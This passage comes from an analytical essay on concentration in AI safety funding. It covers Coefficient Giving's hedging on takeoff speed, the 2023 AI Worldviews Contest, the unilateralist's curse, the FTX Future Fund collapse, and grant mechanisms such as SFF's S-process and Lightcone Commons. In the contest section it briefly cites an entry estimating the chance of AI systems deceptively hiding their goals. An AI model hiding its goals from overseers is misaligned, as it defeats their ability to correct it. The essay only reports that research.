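His answer relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that in a cause such as AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting the whole budget behind the best worldview doubles its 5 units to 10. Giving each worldview a tenth produces 5 + 9 = 14, so spreading the money does more good even when the funder knows which worldview looks best.

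Karnofsky also argued that a funder with staff in several fields could expand quickly in any of them if it changed its mind. He imagined people with different values agreeing on a rule before they knew which of them would be rich. They would probably want whoever got the money to spend some of it on everyone's priorities, because the last dollars spent on a favourite cause do little. He thought the approach suited large funders but made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

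Diminishing returns apply to takeoff scenarios as well. A tenth project preparing for a six-month takeoff may add less than the first project preparing for a six-year one, even if the funder thinks the six-month takeoff is more likely.

Coefficient Giving's formal policy, however, hedges between causes such as AI safety and malaria nets, not between fast and slow takeoffs. *Worldview Diversification*, its current explanation of the practice, lists four worldviews: one centred on global health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Work on catastrophic risks from AI belongs under the second, whatever its assumptions about takeoff.

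The argument for hedging that Coefficient Giving now finds most compelling is that there may be no neutral way to compare moral outlooks, so a funder can't just choose the best one. This argument doesn't apply to takeoff speed either, because takeoff speed is a factual question, and people who disagree about it can still agree on what would settle it. The case for hedging over takeoff therefore has to rely on diminishing returns and the value of being able to switch.

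### The short-timelines team

Within AI safety, Coefficient Giving's clearest hedge is Claire Zabel's team, Short Timelines Special Projects. According to *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 Coefficient Giving hiring notice, the team takes on projects that other teams don't cover well enough and that would matter most if transformative AI came soon. Besides making grants, it can write a proposal for a new organization, find someone to run it, or work with for-profit companies.

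A dedicated team has an advantage over telling all grantmakers to consider short timelines. Grantmakers responsible for one field, such as technical research, have reasons to put it first, so an urgent project that fits nobody's field can go unfunded. Zabel's team can take up that project without first persuading the other grantmakers that transformative AI is near.

The team's brief is timelines, but it also plans some research on takeoff. Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* advertised for researchers to study a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research and then other sciences. They would study how nonprofits could obtain computing power before or during the explosion, and which physical technologies it might make decisive. This is the closest Coefficient Giving's published plans come to a team for a fast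 takeoff.

Coefficient Giving's lack of a matching team for a slow takeoff may be reasonable, since Emily Oehlsen, who leads its work on AI and biosecurity, thinks most of that work is worth doing even if timelines are long. But work that suits long timelines doesn't necessarily suit a slow takeoff. Coefficient Giving's published totals also don't divide its AI grants by timeline or takeoff speed, so outsiders can't tell how much money goes to preparing for each possibility.

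### The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

A funder can also pay outsiders to challenge its beliefs, as Open Philanthropy did with its essay contest on timelines and AI risk. The contest drew 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), the entry most directly about takeoff, won one of the two $50,000 first prizes. Some people expect a "sharp left turn", when AI suddenly becomes far more capable in many fields at once. They often point to human evolution, where abilities grew very quickly after a long period of slow biological change. Pope argued that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks.

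Pope estimated that a brain makes roughly 1.2 billion small adjustments during a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers discard far less learning, so they couldn't get a comparable speedup by starting to retain it. Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected it to be less abrupt than the human jump and to allow experiments along the way.

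A critic replied that animals had long been able to pass on what they learned, for example by imitation, so culture may have done something other than remove a bottleneck. If we don't know what caused the human jump, we can't rule out a similar one in AI. The disagreement matters to a funder because safety methods tested on today's systems have a good chance of still working in a fast takeoff if Pope is right, but that is much less certain if the critic is right.

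The other first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for an argument about interest rates. People who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so a widespread belief in short timelines should push long-term rates up. In early 2023, inflation-adjusted rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly mistaken. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to their essay, argues that interest rates are a poor guide to AI timelines, because an investor who bets on short timelines and wins gets the money when it hardly matters, and so has little reason to place the bet.

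The second prizes, of $37,500, went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance of AI systems deceptively hiding their goals below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who used classes of comparable events to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The third prizes, of $25,000, went to Michael Cohen for an argument that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and to Alex Bates for work on how uncertain inputs affect forecasts of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute won a separate $75,000 prize for its tournament on existential risk.

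The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism, but weaker evidence that it hedged. Most of the winners argued that AI would arrive later or be less dangerous, so the prizes mainly rewarded challenges from one direction. Schukraft said that the judges disagreed with some of the winning conclusions and that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. The announcement didn't mention any grant that had changed because of the entries. To hedge, a funder has to pay for a programme that assumes the critics are right, and $225,000 in prizes can't substitute for that.

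### The unilateralist's curse

Adding funders has a downside even if all of them are competent and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations where any one of several people can start a project that affects everyone. Each person estimates the project's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so a harmful project goes ahead if even one person mistakenly judges it beneficial. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

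In AI safety, the harmful project might be research that turns out to make AI more dangerous, or a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against regulation. Suppose each of *N* independent funders has a probability *p* of wrongly backing it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.1, the chance that at least one funder goes ahead is 10% for one funder, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Bostrom and colleagues get similar results from a model with normally distributed errors. When a project's true value is one standard deviation below zero, this chance reaches about 50% with only four people.

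But independence also protects good projects. Suppose each funder has a 50% chance of rejecting a good project, because funders are busy and turn down most of what they see.

| Independent funders | Chance that at least one backs a harmful project | Chance that all reject a good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |

With equal numbers of good and harmful proposals, going from one funder to five makes a harmful project 31 percentage points more likely to go ahead and a good one 47 points more likely. Five funders are better than one unless a typical harmful project does more than 1.5 times as much damage as a typical good one does good. Going from five to ten adds another 24 points for harmful projects and only 3 for good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the damage is less than an eighth of the benefit. These figures depend on the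 assumed error rates, but they support having a handful of funders, which Lewars also favours, rather than one or dozens.

Independent funders can keep most of the protection that good projects get from having several possible backers, while reducing the risk that one funder backs a harmful project. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people share their evidence, raise their own standards to allow for the unilateralist's curse, or defer to a group decision. In their model, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 standard deviations for two and 1 for four. A majority vote is more effective. If five funders each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project, the chance that a majority approves it is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single funder. Voting on every grant would again lead to good projects being rejected, so funders would do better to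 vote only on proposals that at least one of them considers dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest person decides, so Lewars isn't quite right to say that none of the paper's remedies gives the decision to one person. The rule would remove the group's bias towards acting, but it wouldn't protect against that person's own mistakes, which is one reason they prefer other rules.

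No funder of similar size can overrule a dominant funder or show it that its judgement is unusual. One commenter on Muehlhauser's hiring appeal cited Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks bad in hindsight. The unilateralist's curse can also arise inside a large funder. Two people can usually approve a grant at Coefficient Giving, so a doubtful project has many chances to find two supporters on the staff, and it may be funded unless their colleagues hear about it and object.

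History doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that dissidents acting alone started much of what people now regard as progress, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good.

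The curse also depends on the funders' errors being independent. If five funders all make the same mistake about takeoff, they will back or reject a project together, so a bad project is as likely to be funded as it would be with one funder. Defenders of a single funder can argue that new funders would share Coefficient Giving's beliefs and so add little, or that they would disagree enough to back dangerous projects, but each argument weakens the other.

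### Why grantees find it hard to diversify

Even if several funders would be better, grantees may not be able to find them. An analysis posted on an online forum in late 2024 explained why. It counted about $778 million given across the whole effective altruism movement, not only AI safety, in 2023, of which $691 million, or 89%, came from Open Philanthropy. If all of that money goes to the same group of organizations, they must get 89% of their income from Open Philanthropy on average, weighted by budget.

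In a hypothetical group of ten organizations with equal budgets, if two reduced Open Philanthropy's share of their income to half, the other eight would have to get 99% of theirs from it. A third organization couldn't do the same, because there wouldn't be enough money from other funders. The analysis concluded that small organizations could diversify, but that it was close to impossible for those with budgets above $5 million.

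The author considered several ways to reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy. Individual donors in the movement might give $25–50 million a year between them, a small fraction of what Open Philanthropy gave. Organizations could cut salaries and other costs, or charge for their work. Splitting Open Philanthropy into independent parts would duplicate effort, and Moskovitz and Tuna would probably refuse. The author recommended looking for new donors, spending a little less and charging for some work, but mostly accepting the dependence, because a smaller budget would do less good.

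The 89% figure depends on which donors the author counted. The analysis excluded $318 million from GiveWell, much of it from donors outside the movement, and including that money would lower Open Philanthropy's share to 63%. Some commenters pointed to other donors who fund similar work without belonging to the movement. FAR.AI raised $30 million from several funders in 2025, which suggests that the claim about large organizations was too strong for AI safety.

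More AI safety organizations could limit Coefficient Giving to half of their income in 2026 than in 2025. By Manifund's figures for AI safety alone, Coefficient Giving's share of funding was 72% in 2025 and should be about 54% in 2026. If the field consisted of ten equal organizations, five could stay within that limit at 72%, while nine could at 54%, with the tenth getting 90% of its income from Coefficient Giving. If every grantee in 2025 had refused to take more than half of its budget from Coefficient Giving, other funders could have matched $157 million of Coefficient Giving's $409 million. In 2026 they could match about $850 million of its $1 billion.

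In practice the match will be worse, because the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of that $850 million and much of its programme concerns other subjects. Very large grants are also hard to balance. Matching Resolution's $160 million would take four-fifths of what Manifund expects Longview to give this year. Still, depending on one funder made more sense when little other money was available.

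### One leadership and one main donor

Coefficient Giving has already missed something important once despite its internal hedge. By its own account, it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that AISTOF, a separate and much smaller fund, was already paying for some of that research. During the delay, the protection came from this other funder rather than from another team inside Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving then more than tripled its technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

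Its teams aren't independent the way separate funders can be. Oehlsen and her deputy, George Rosenfeld, set strategy for all five teams working on AI and biosecurity, including Zabel's, and decide how to divide scarce staff time among them. In 2026 they advertised for a senior researcher to study, among other questions, how the division should update its views on AI timelines and what it should change as a result. A mistake in that research could affect all five teams. Zabel's team also grew out of the existing organization, where she had run the capacity-building team from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Claire Zabel*.

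Leaders can also change their minds together. In the annual letter Coefficient Giving published in March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that people with short timelines had made more accurate predictions than he had. As a result, the organization's leaders and the heads of its AI teams were paying more attention to short timelines. That may well be the right response to the evidence. But a hedge is most useful when leaders are confident and wrong, and an internal team then has to ask those same leaders for staff and money.

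The organization also has fewer in-house experts on the question than it used to. Davidson, who wrote its main report on takeoff speed, left in 2025, as did Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, another senior researcher on AI strategy. Berger welcomed the growth of outside groups that do such work, and said that rebuilding an internal AI research team might be a priority for 2026.

Karnofsky described part of this problem in 2016, when he wrote that Open Philanthropy was making a fairly small number of bets, even with grants in many causes, and that the reasoning behind each bet had common elements. The problem is worse within a single cause, where the same few people assess the evidence for every team.

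Coefficient Giving could strengthen its hedge by, for example, giving one team a fixed budget for five years to prepare for a slow takeoff and letting that team make grants that Oehlsen considered mistaken. But she would still choose the team's leader, and most of the money would still come from Good Ventures, which can stop funding a subject, as it did with research on digital minds.

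## The case for several independent funders

A separate organization with its own leaders and money could make grants that Coefficient Giving considers mistaken, which a team inside Coefficient Giving can't count on doing. In 2026 Lewars asked donors to imagine two versions of 2027 with the same total spending, one in which Coefficient Giving is twice as big and one in which there are two organizations of its present size. Lewars prefers the version with two organizations.

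Based on Manifund's estimates for 2026, another $1 billion given to AI safety through Coefficient Giving would raise the Herfindahl index of funder concentration from 0.33 to 0.51, equivalent to two equal funders. The same sum given by a new organization would lower it to 0.26, equivalent to nearly four. Whether the new organization would also protect the field from a mistake about takeoff depends on how it chose its grants.

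### One buyer of projects

Lewars compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The textbook example is a mine that is the only employer in a town. Its workers can't go elsewhere, so it can pay them less than competing mines would. It also hires fewer people, because attracting one more worker means raising everyone's pay.

The analogy explains grant sizes poorly, because Coefficient Giving makes no profit from small grants and encouraged Redwood to ask for more. It better explains what grantees offer. Miners with one possible employer learn the skills that employer needs, and a research group with one possible funder tends to propose what that funder will consider. Lewars argues that a dominant funder largely decides which causes and organizations anyone evaluates. This would do no harm if the funder had perfect judgement and could adapt quickly.

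His test for over-concentration is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He thinks that across Coefficient Giving's causes, often no one could. In AI safety, it depends on how many grantees need a new majority funder at once. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood averages at least $35 million a year. Replacing half of that would take about 9% of what Manifund expects Longview to give in 2026, so Longview could probably do it. If Coefficient Giving left AI safety altogether, all its grantees there would compete for the other funders' $850 million or so, much of which already has a use.

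Lewars also writes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. Manifund's November estimates support this for every funder listed except Longview, which is a fifth of Coefficient Giving's size, and the OpenAI Foundation, which is a quarter of its size.

### Lewars's other arguments

When one funder dominates, a single programme officer's uncertain decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and the whole field shares that officer's blind spots. Lewars accepts that a large funder can try to hedge internally, but he expects the same people to hedge better in separate organizations. As a small example, AISTOF made early grants for technical safety while Coefficient Giving was slow to expand there. The field also depends on one organization's assets and reputation, and a scandal could damage both.

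He doubts that any one organization can be good at grants of every size. A $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established one need different deadlines, checks and tolerance for risk. In global health, small charities have reported long waits for GiveWell to evaluate them. In AI safety, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025) that Open Philanthropy was short of staff and could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organizations that needed less than $250,000. He suggested that small donors find such projects and pass the best ones on to Open Philanthropy. More grantmakers would help even if their money came from the same source, as some of BlueDot's does.

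Limits on how fast a grantmaker can grow are another reason to want two organizations. Lewars expects AI wealth to bring in $37 billion or more, and he is sceptical that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, so by that rule of thumb they could give at most $2.8 billion the next year, and the rest would go unspent. Coefficient Giving's total giving is roughly doubling in 2026, which fits the rule, but its AI safety commitments are nearly tripling, so the rule is a poor guide to how fast giving to one cause can grow.

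Lewars's example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting his own. Many people praised Buffett for putting results before ego. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have been better, and notes that Buffett has since excluded the Gates Foundation from his legacy and, in 2026, from his mid-year gifts. Lewars doesn't claim that Buffett did this mainly because of worries about concentration, so the episode is better evidence that donors change their minds than that a second foundation would have achieved more.

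Lewars concedes, besides the talent war and the unilateralist's curse, that new foundations might add little variety if they hired from the same pool of people. He replies that there are capable people outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This reply is persuasive for global health but less so for AI safety, since few aid professionals will have studied takeoff.

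Through his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, Lewars increasingly advises donors from technology and AI companies, and he wants his own fund to grow from about $3 million a year to $50–100 million. He declares this conflict of interest, which matters most for his advice that donors spread their money and consult an adviser. His concern about dependence has better support, because Coefficient Giving shares much of it despite having the opposite interest.

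### Coefficient Giving's call for more funders

In its October 2025 call for more AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. It also claimed that outside donors can typically find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable ones Good Ventures still funds.

A gap that large can persist because Coefficient Giving only recommends grants. Berger (2024) stressed in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it is not a foundation and doesn't ultimately control Moskovitz and Tuna's money. When Good Ventures left some sub-causes in 2024, it said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

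Todd provides a partial outside check on how much such restrictions matter. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Todd compared organizations that Good Ventures would fund with those it wouldn't, or wouldn't fund fully. The latter included Republican-leaning think tanks, groups that teach high-school students, and think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem under American influence. Todd guessed that they could access only about a quarter of philanthropic money for AI safety, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. That range overlaps with Coefficient Giving's, but Todd was judging one grant round, and Good Ventures reopened to some of this work on 1 October 2025, the day before the call appeared.

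Grantees' own limits on money from one source can also multiply the value of money from other funders. If a grantee refuses to take more than half of its income from Good Ventures, each dollar from another funder lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, planned its 2024 budget with separate targets for money from funders other than Open Philanthropy, its largest funder.

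Suppose a dollar spent by that grantee does *v* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The outside dollar does *v* units of good and brings in a Good Ventures dollar that does another *v*. That second dollar would otherwise have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside donor's multiple is

*v* + *v* − 1 = 2*v* − 1

A grantee 1.5 times as good as the marginal one therefore gives the donor a multiple of 2, and one three times as good gives a multiple of 5. Some of this advantage comes from being a different donor, regardless of the donor's views on AI.

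The multiple is evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff know of good grants that Good Ventures can't or won't fully fund. The same staff choose the recommended grants and estimate their value, so the multiple isn't evidence that outside donors have better judgement. If the staff were wrong about takeoff, they could overrate both the recommended grants and Good Ventures' marginal ones, and the ratio between the two might hardly change. A donor who accepted every recommendation would add money, and perhaps political variety, to a portfolio based on the same beliefs.

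### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, AI safety had a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which distributed money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. At its launch in February, the fund promised to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion (Invezz, 2022). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by late June. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth $20 million. The fund had also given $15 million to Longview, so part of another grantmaker's budget depended on FTX.

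Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that FTX failed in November and the Future Fund's team resigned on the 10th. In their resignation letter, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. Months later, some grantees still had no money and others feared having to repay what they had received, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. FTX's new managers were trying to recover funds for its creditors. Grantees who had received money also faced an ethical dilemma about keeping it.

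The loss of future spending was far larger than the loss of grants already promised. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future funding for global catastrophic risks fell by more than half. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of money in a field grows with the logarithm of the total, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total, and halving the total doubles that value. Grants that had looked worthwhile now had to compete with better projects that had lost their funder.

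FTX collapsed in the same year that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half, largely because of Meta's share price. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and related community-building for about a month and a half. Its staff then ranked nearly all the grants they had made in those areas over the previous 18 months and set a higher bar. Karnofsky (2023) reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that only 40–70% of that money would have met the new bar. The growing number of good projects was another reason for the higher bar, but the loss of FTX's funding made money harder to get even for groups that had never applied for it.

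Open Philanthropy was also the main source of help for stranded grantees. It invited applications from those in its own focus areas, but judged them by its usual standard and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. Open Philanthropy reports giving $753,162 to help individuals change career plans, along with separate grants to organizations, including $350,000 over three years for a University of Maryland team that studies how neural networks generalize. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* publicized another option after many organizations asked for fast money. In this programme, volunteers with their own budgets can approve grants at any time of year.

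Lewars cites the collapse as a warning about relying on one organization. It is also a warning about adding a funder and then planning as though its money were certain. Grantees who relied only on the Future Fund were worse off than those who relied only on Open Philanthropy, and they did not benefit from having two funders in the field until Open Philanthropy agreed to step in.

### Income, permission and belief

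People who want to diversify AI safety funding may be asking for steadier income, money with fewer restrictions, or funders with independent beliefs about how AI will develop.

Having several funders steadies a grantee's income if one fails or loses interest. Suppose each funder has a 2% chance of collapsing in a given year, independently of the others. A grantee with one funder has a 2% chance of losing everything. With two equal funders, it has about a 4% chance of losing half its income and a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing all of it. The average loss is the same, but most organizations would survive losing half much more easily. The benefit is smaller if the funders' fortunes fall together, as Bankman-Fried's and Moskovitz's did in 2022.

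When there are several independent funders, one can pay for work that the main donor avoids for legal, political or personal reasons. For example, the head of Lightcone, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, said in a discussion below the letter by Beckstead and colleagues that he had preferred Future Fund money to Open Philanthropy's, partly because he expected it to leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims. Having more funders also makes it easier for a charity to refuse a donor's advice. Lewars points out that even someone who gives $100 million has less influence over a charity in a field with many other donors.

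Independent beliefs among funders matter when one of them is wrong. In a hypothetical case, an existing funder and a new one each have $50 million a year, and ten organizations each cost $10 million. The existing funder expects a slow takeoff and supports only work that needs several years. Work that could be done sooner gets funded only if the new funder supports it.

| What the new funder does | If the existing funder leaves | If takeoff is fast |
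|---|---|---|
| Shares the cost of ten organizations that the existing funder chose | All ten lose half their income | None has prepared for it |
| Shares the existing funder's beliefs, but supports five organizations that its donor rules out | Five close | None has prepared for it |
| Expects a fast takeoff and supports five organizations that prepare for one | Five close | Five have prepared for it |

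Only a new funder with different beliefs about takeoff protects the field if the existing funder is wrong, but it doesn't make any single organization's income safer. The Herfindahl index is 0.5 in every case.

In practice, the benefits overlap somewhat. Todd's list of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding included the regulation of explosive growth, which matters most if takeoff is fast. A donor could have funded that work as a hedge against a fast takeoff without expecting one. Similarly, a grantee with several sources of income can more safely work on a scenario that its largest funder considers unlikely. In both cases, though, someone has to believe that the neglected scenario deserves attention before money with fewer restrictions can help.

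Separate organizations don't necessarily judge independently either. In 2022 Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Berger recalls that huge commitments from FTX, a newer large funder, had made money look abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. In hindsight, he thought he should have objected to this one. The venue cost £14.9 million and sold for £6 million in 2025, according to Lewars.

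Conversely, organizations that judge separately can share a source of money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as GiveWell expected to grant that year. GiveWell still chooses the charities, but most of its budget now depends on Coefficient Giving. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a response to the announcement, raises much the same concern about concentration as Lewars. A similar arrangement in AI safety could still hedge against an error about takeoff, provided the recipient formed its own view and could keep the money after disagreeing with the funder.

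If independent funders investigated takeoff separately and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be better evidence than one funder's opinion, though the field would still be unprepared if they were all wrong. A donor who mainly wants to protect good organizations can share the cost of their existing grants, and one who wants to fund what Good Ventures avoids can ask Coefficient Giving for a list. But a donor who wants to hedge against Coefficient Giving's view of takeoff has to let someone else choose the grants, and accept some that Coefficient Giving would have turned down.

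## The case for changing how grants are decided

Some people in AI safety care more about how a funder reaches its decisions than about how many funders there are, because ten donors who all defer to one adviser make a single bet on takeoff, while one donor can make ten by delegating to people with different views. Jaan Tallinn provided all the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round, but twelve part-time recommenders worked out how to divide it. The Herfindahl index of concentration for that round is 1 when counted by donor. Counted by belief, it would have been 0.08 if each recommender had directed an equal sum according to an independent view of takeoff.

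### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that recommenders in the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation") estimate how much good another dollar would do for an applicant at each level of funding. These estimates form a curve, which normally falls because applicants spend their first dollars on their most urgent needs. The recommender can set the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

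According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then spends the budget in small steps, with the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, it gives a little of one recommender's money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. This moves the applicant down the recommender's curve, where another dollar is worth less, so the next one may go elsewhere. Recommenders look at the results, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves until the last meeting. The donor can still change the final amounts.

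In this example, two recommenders have $1 million each, and three applicants can each use up to $1 million. One recommender expects takeoff to last six months, and the other expects six years. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks each applicant's first and second $500,000 would do.

| Applicant | Fast-takeoff recommender | Slow-takeoff recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency procedures | 10, then 7 | 1, then 0 | 5.5, then 3.5 |
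| Doctoral programme | 1, then 0 | 10, then 7 | 5.5, then 3.5 |
| Model testing | 6, then 5 | 6, then 5 | 6, then 5 |

In the S-process, the fast-takeoff recommender puts its first $500,000 into emergency procedures and its second there too, because the second still scores 7, compared with 6 for model testing. The other recommender does the same with the doctoral programme, so model testing gets nothing. A funder that averaged the scores and chose the four highest-scoring blocks of $500,000 would give model testing $1 million and the other two $500,000 each.

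Here, the fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff recommenders both value the averaged result at 22 and the S-process result at 18. Each would gain if both moved $500,000 to model testing, but neither would gain by moving alone. This is one reason for recommenders to talk to each other, since a deal between them would produce the same grants as averaging.

But averaging gives more influence to recommenders who exaggerate their scores. If the fast-takeoff recommender doubled every score, averaging would give emergency procedures and model testing $1 million each and the doctoral programme nothing. The S-process result wouldn't change, because it depends only on how each recommender ranks the options.

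Averaging can also leave a minority's preferred project without funding. If five of six recommenders expect a slow takeoff, averaging splits the $2 million between the doctoral programme and model testing. Under the S-process, the sixth recommender still controls a sixth of the money, so emergency procedures get $333,000 that would otherwise go to model testing. Compared with averaging, this does 3.3 units more good if takeoff is fast and 2.7 units less if it is slow. On these invented numbers, the S-process is better only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 44%, although just one recommender in six expects one. Protecting the minority therefore makes most sense when the majority's agreement is weak evidence, for example because all five relied on the same forecast.

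### Tracks and speculation grants

SFF used both methods in 2025. It added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves averaged those of the twelve human recommenders, and used it to allocate $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total. Six of the twelve people worked in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three in the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people. The results for four applicants, in thousands of dollars, show how far the groups differed.

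| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |

Three people accounted for 97% of what MIRI received, while FAR.AI got most of its money from the average. The zeros should be interpreted cautiously, because an applicant already well funded by one group would have needed less from the others. Even so, the Survival and Flourishing Fund explicitly says that the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

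That helps with hedging, but it also increases the risk from the unilateralist's curse. If twelve recommenders each had an independent 10% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one did would be 72%. Recommenders can't veto a grant, though they can publicly disown it. In 2025, at least two disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received a recommendation for $667,000. The main safeguards are discussion and the donor's final check.

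Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and planned $10–20 million for the main one and $2–4 million for each of the others. Recommenders in any track can assess any eligible application. Separate theme rounds, with their own recommenders, cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. No track or theme concerns takeoff speed, though a future one could. In 2024 the fund ran a $4.1 million round solely for safeguards built into AI hardware, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

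A track's planned budget is also a poor guide to how much its recommenders will direct. In 2025, SFF expected the Freedom recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $14 million, almost as much as the six Main Track recommenders. The Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders probably explain part of the difference, so a donor can invite people with varied views and still let a few of them direct most of the money.

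Before recommenders evaluate an application, the applicant normally needs one of SFF's speculation grants, which are made by volunteers chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add other applications, but rarely do. SFF replenishes the volunteers' budgets in a later round, which gives them a reason to predict what recommenders will like, although they don't know who the recommenders will be. A project that assumes an unpopular takeoff speed could fail at this stage, before a sympathetic recommender evaluates it.

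### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone, helped build SFF's software. On the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he complained that SFF's small board had been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allowed. In July he introduced an alternative that is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

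Donors on the platform can rank projects, evaluators (its name for recommenders) or both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the rest. Evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know and recommend organizations that never applied. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, and nobody can block another donor's grant.

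Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if others gave as much. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each. Two small donors brought the total to about $24 million, though Habryka expected the round to distribute around $20 million. These contributions have a Herfindahl index of 0.25, the same as for four equal funders and lower than the 0.33 for AI safety as a whole. By mid-November, the platform had decided the round's grants and published a report on them, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*.

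Donors can bring their own evaluators, which matters more for shared error than the number of donors does. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out the views of one such evaluator, who is wary of training programmes that defer to consensus or mainly supply staff to AI companies. A donor worried that the field is ignoring slow takeoff could appoint an evaluator who expects one. Sponsors can also attract particular kinds of applicants. For example, the nonprofit Ought sponsors Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, a separate application route whose applicants also enter the standard round.

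### Regrantors who decide alone

Manifund's regrantors can sometimes approve a grant within days, and a regrantor with an unpopular view of takeoff speed doesn't have to persuade anyone else before making a grant. The grants are public, so others can object to a bad one, though possibly after the money has gone out.

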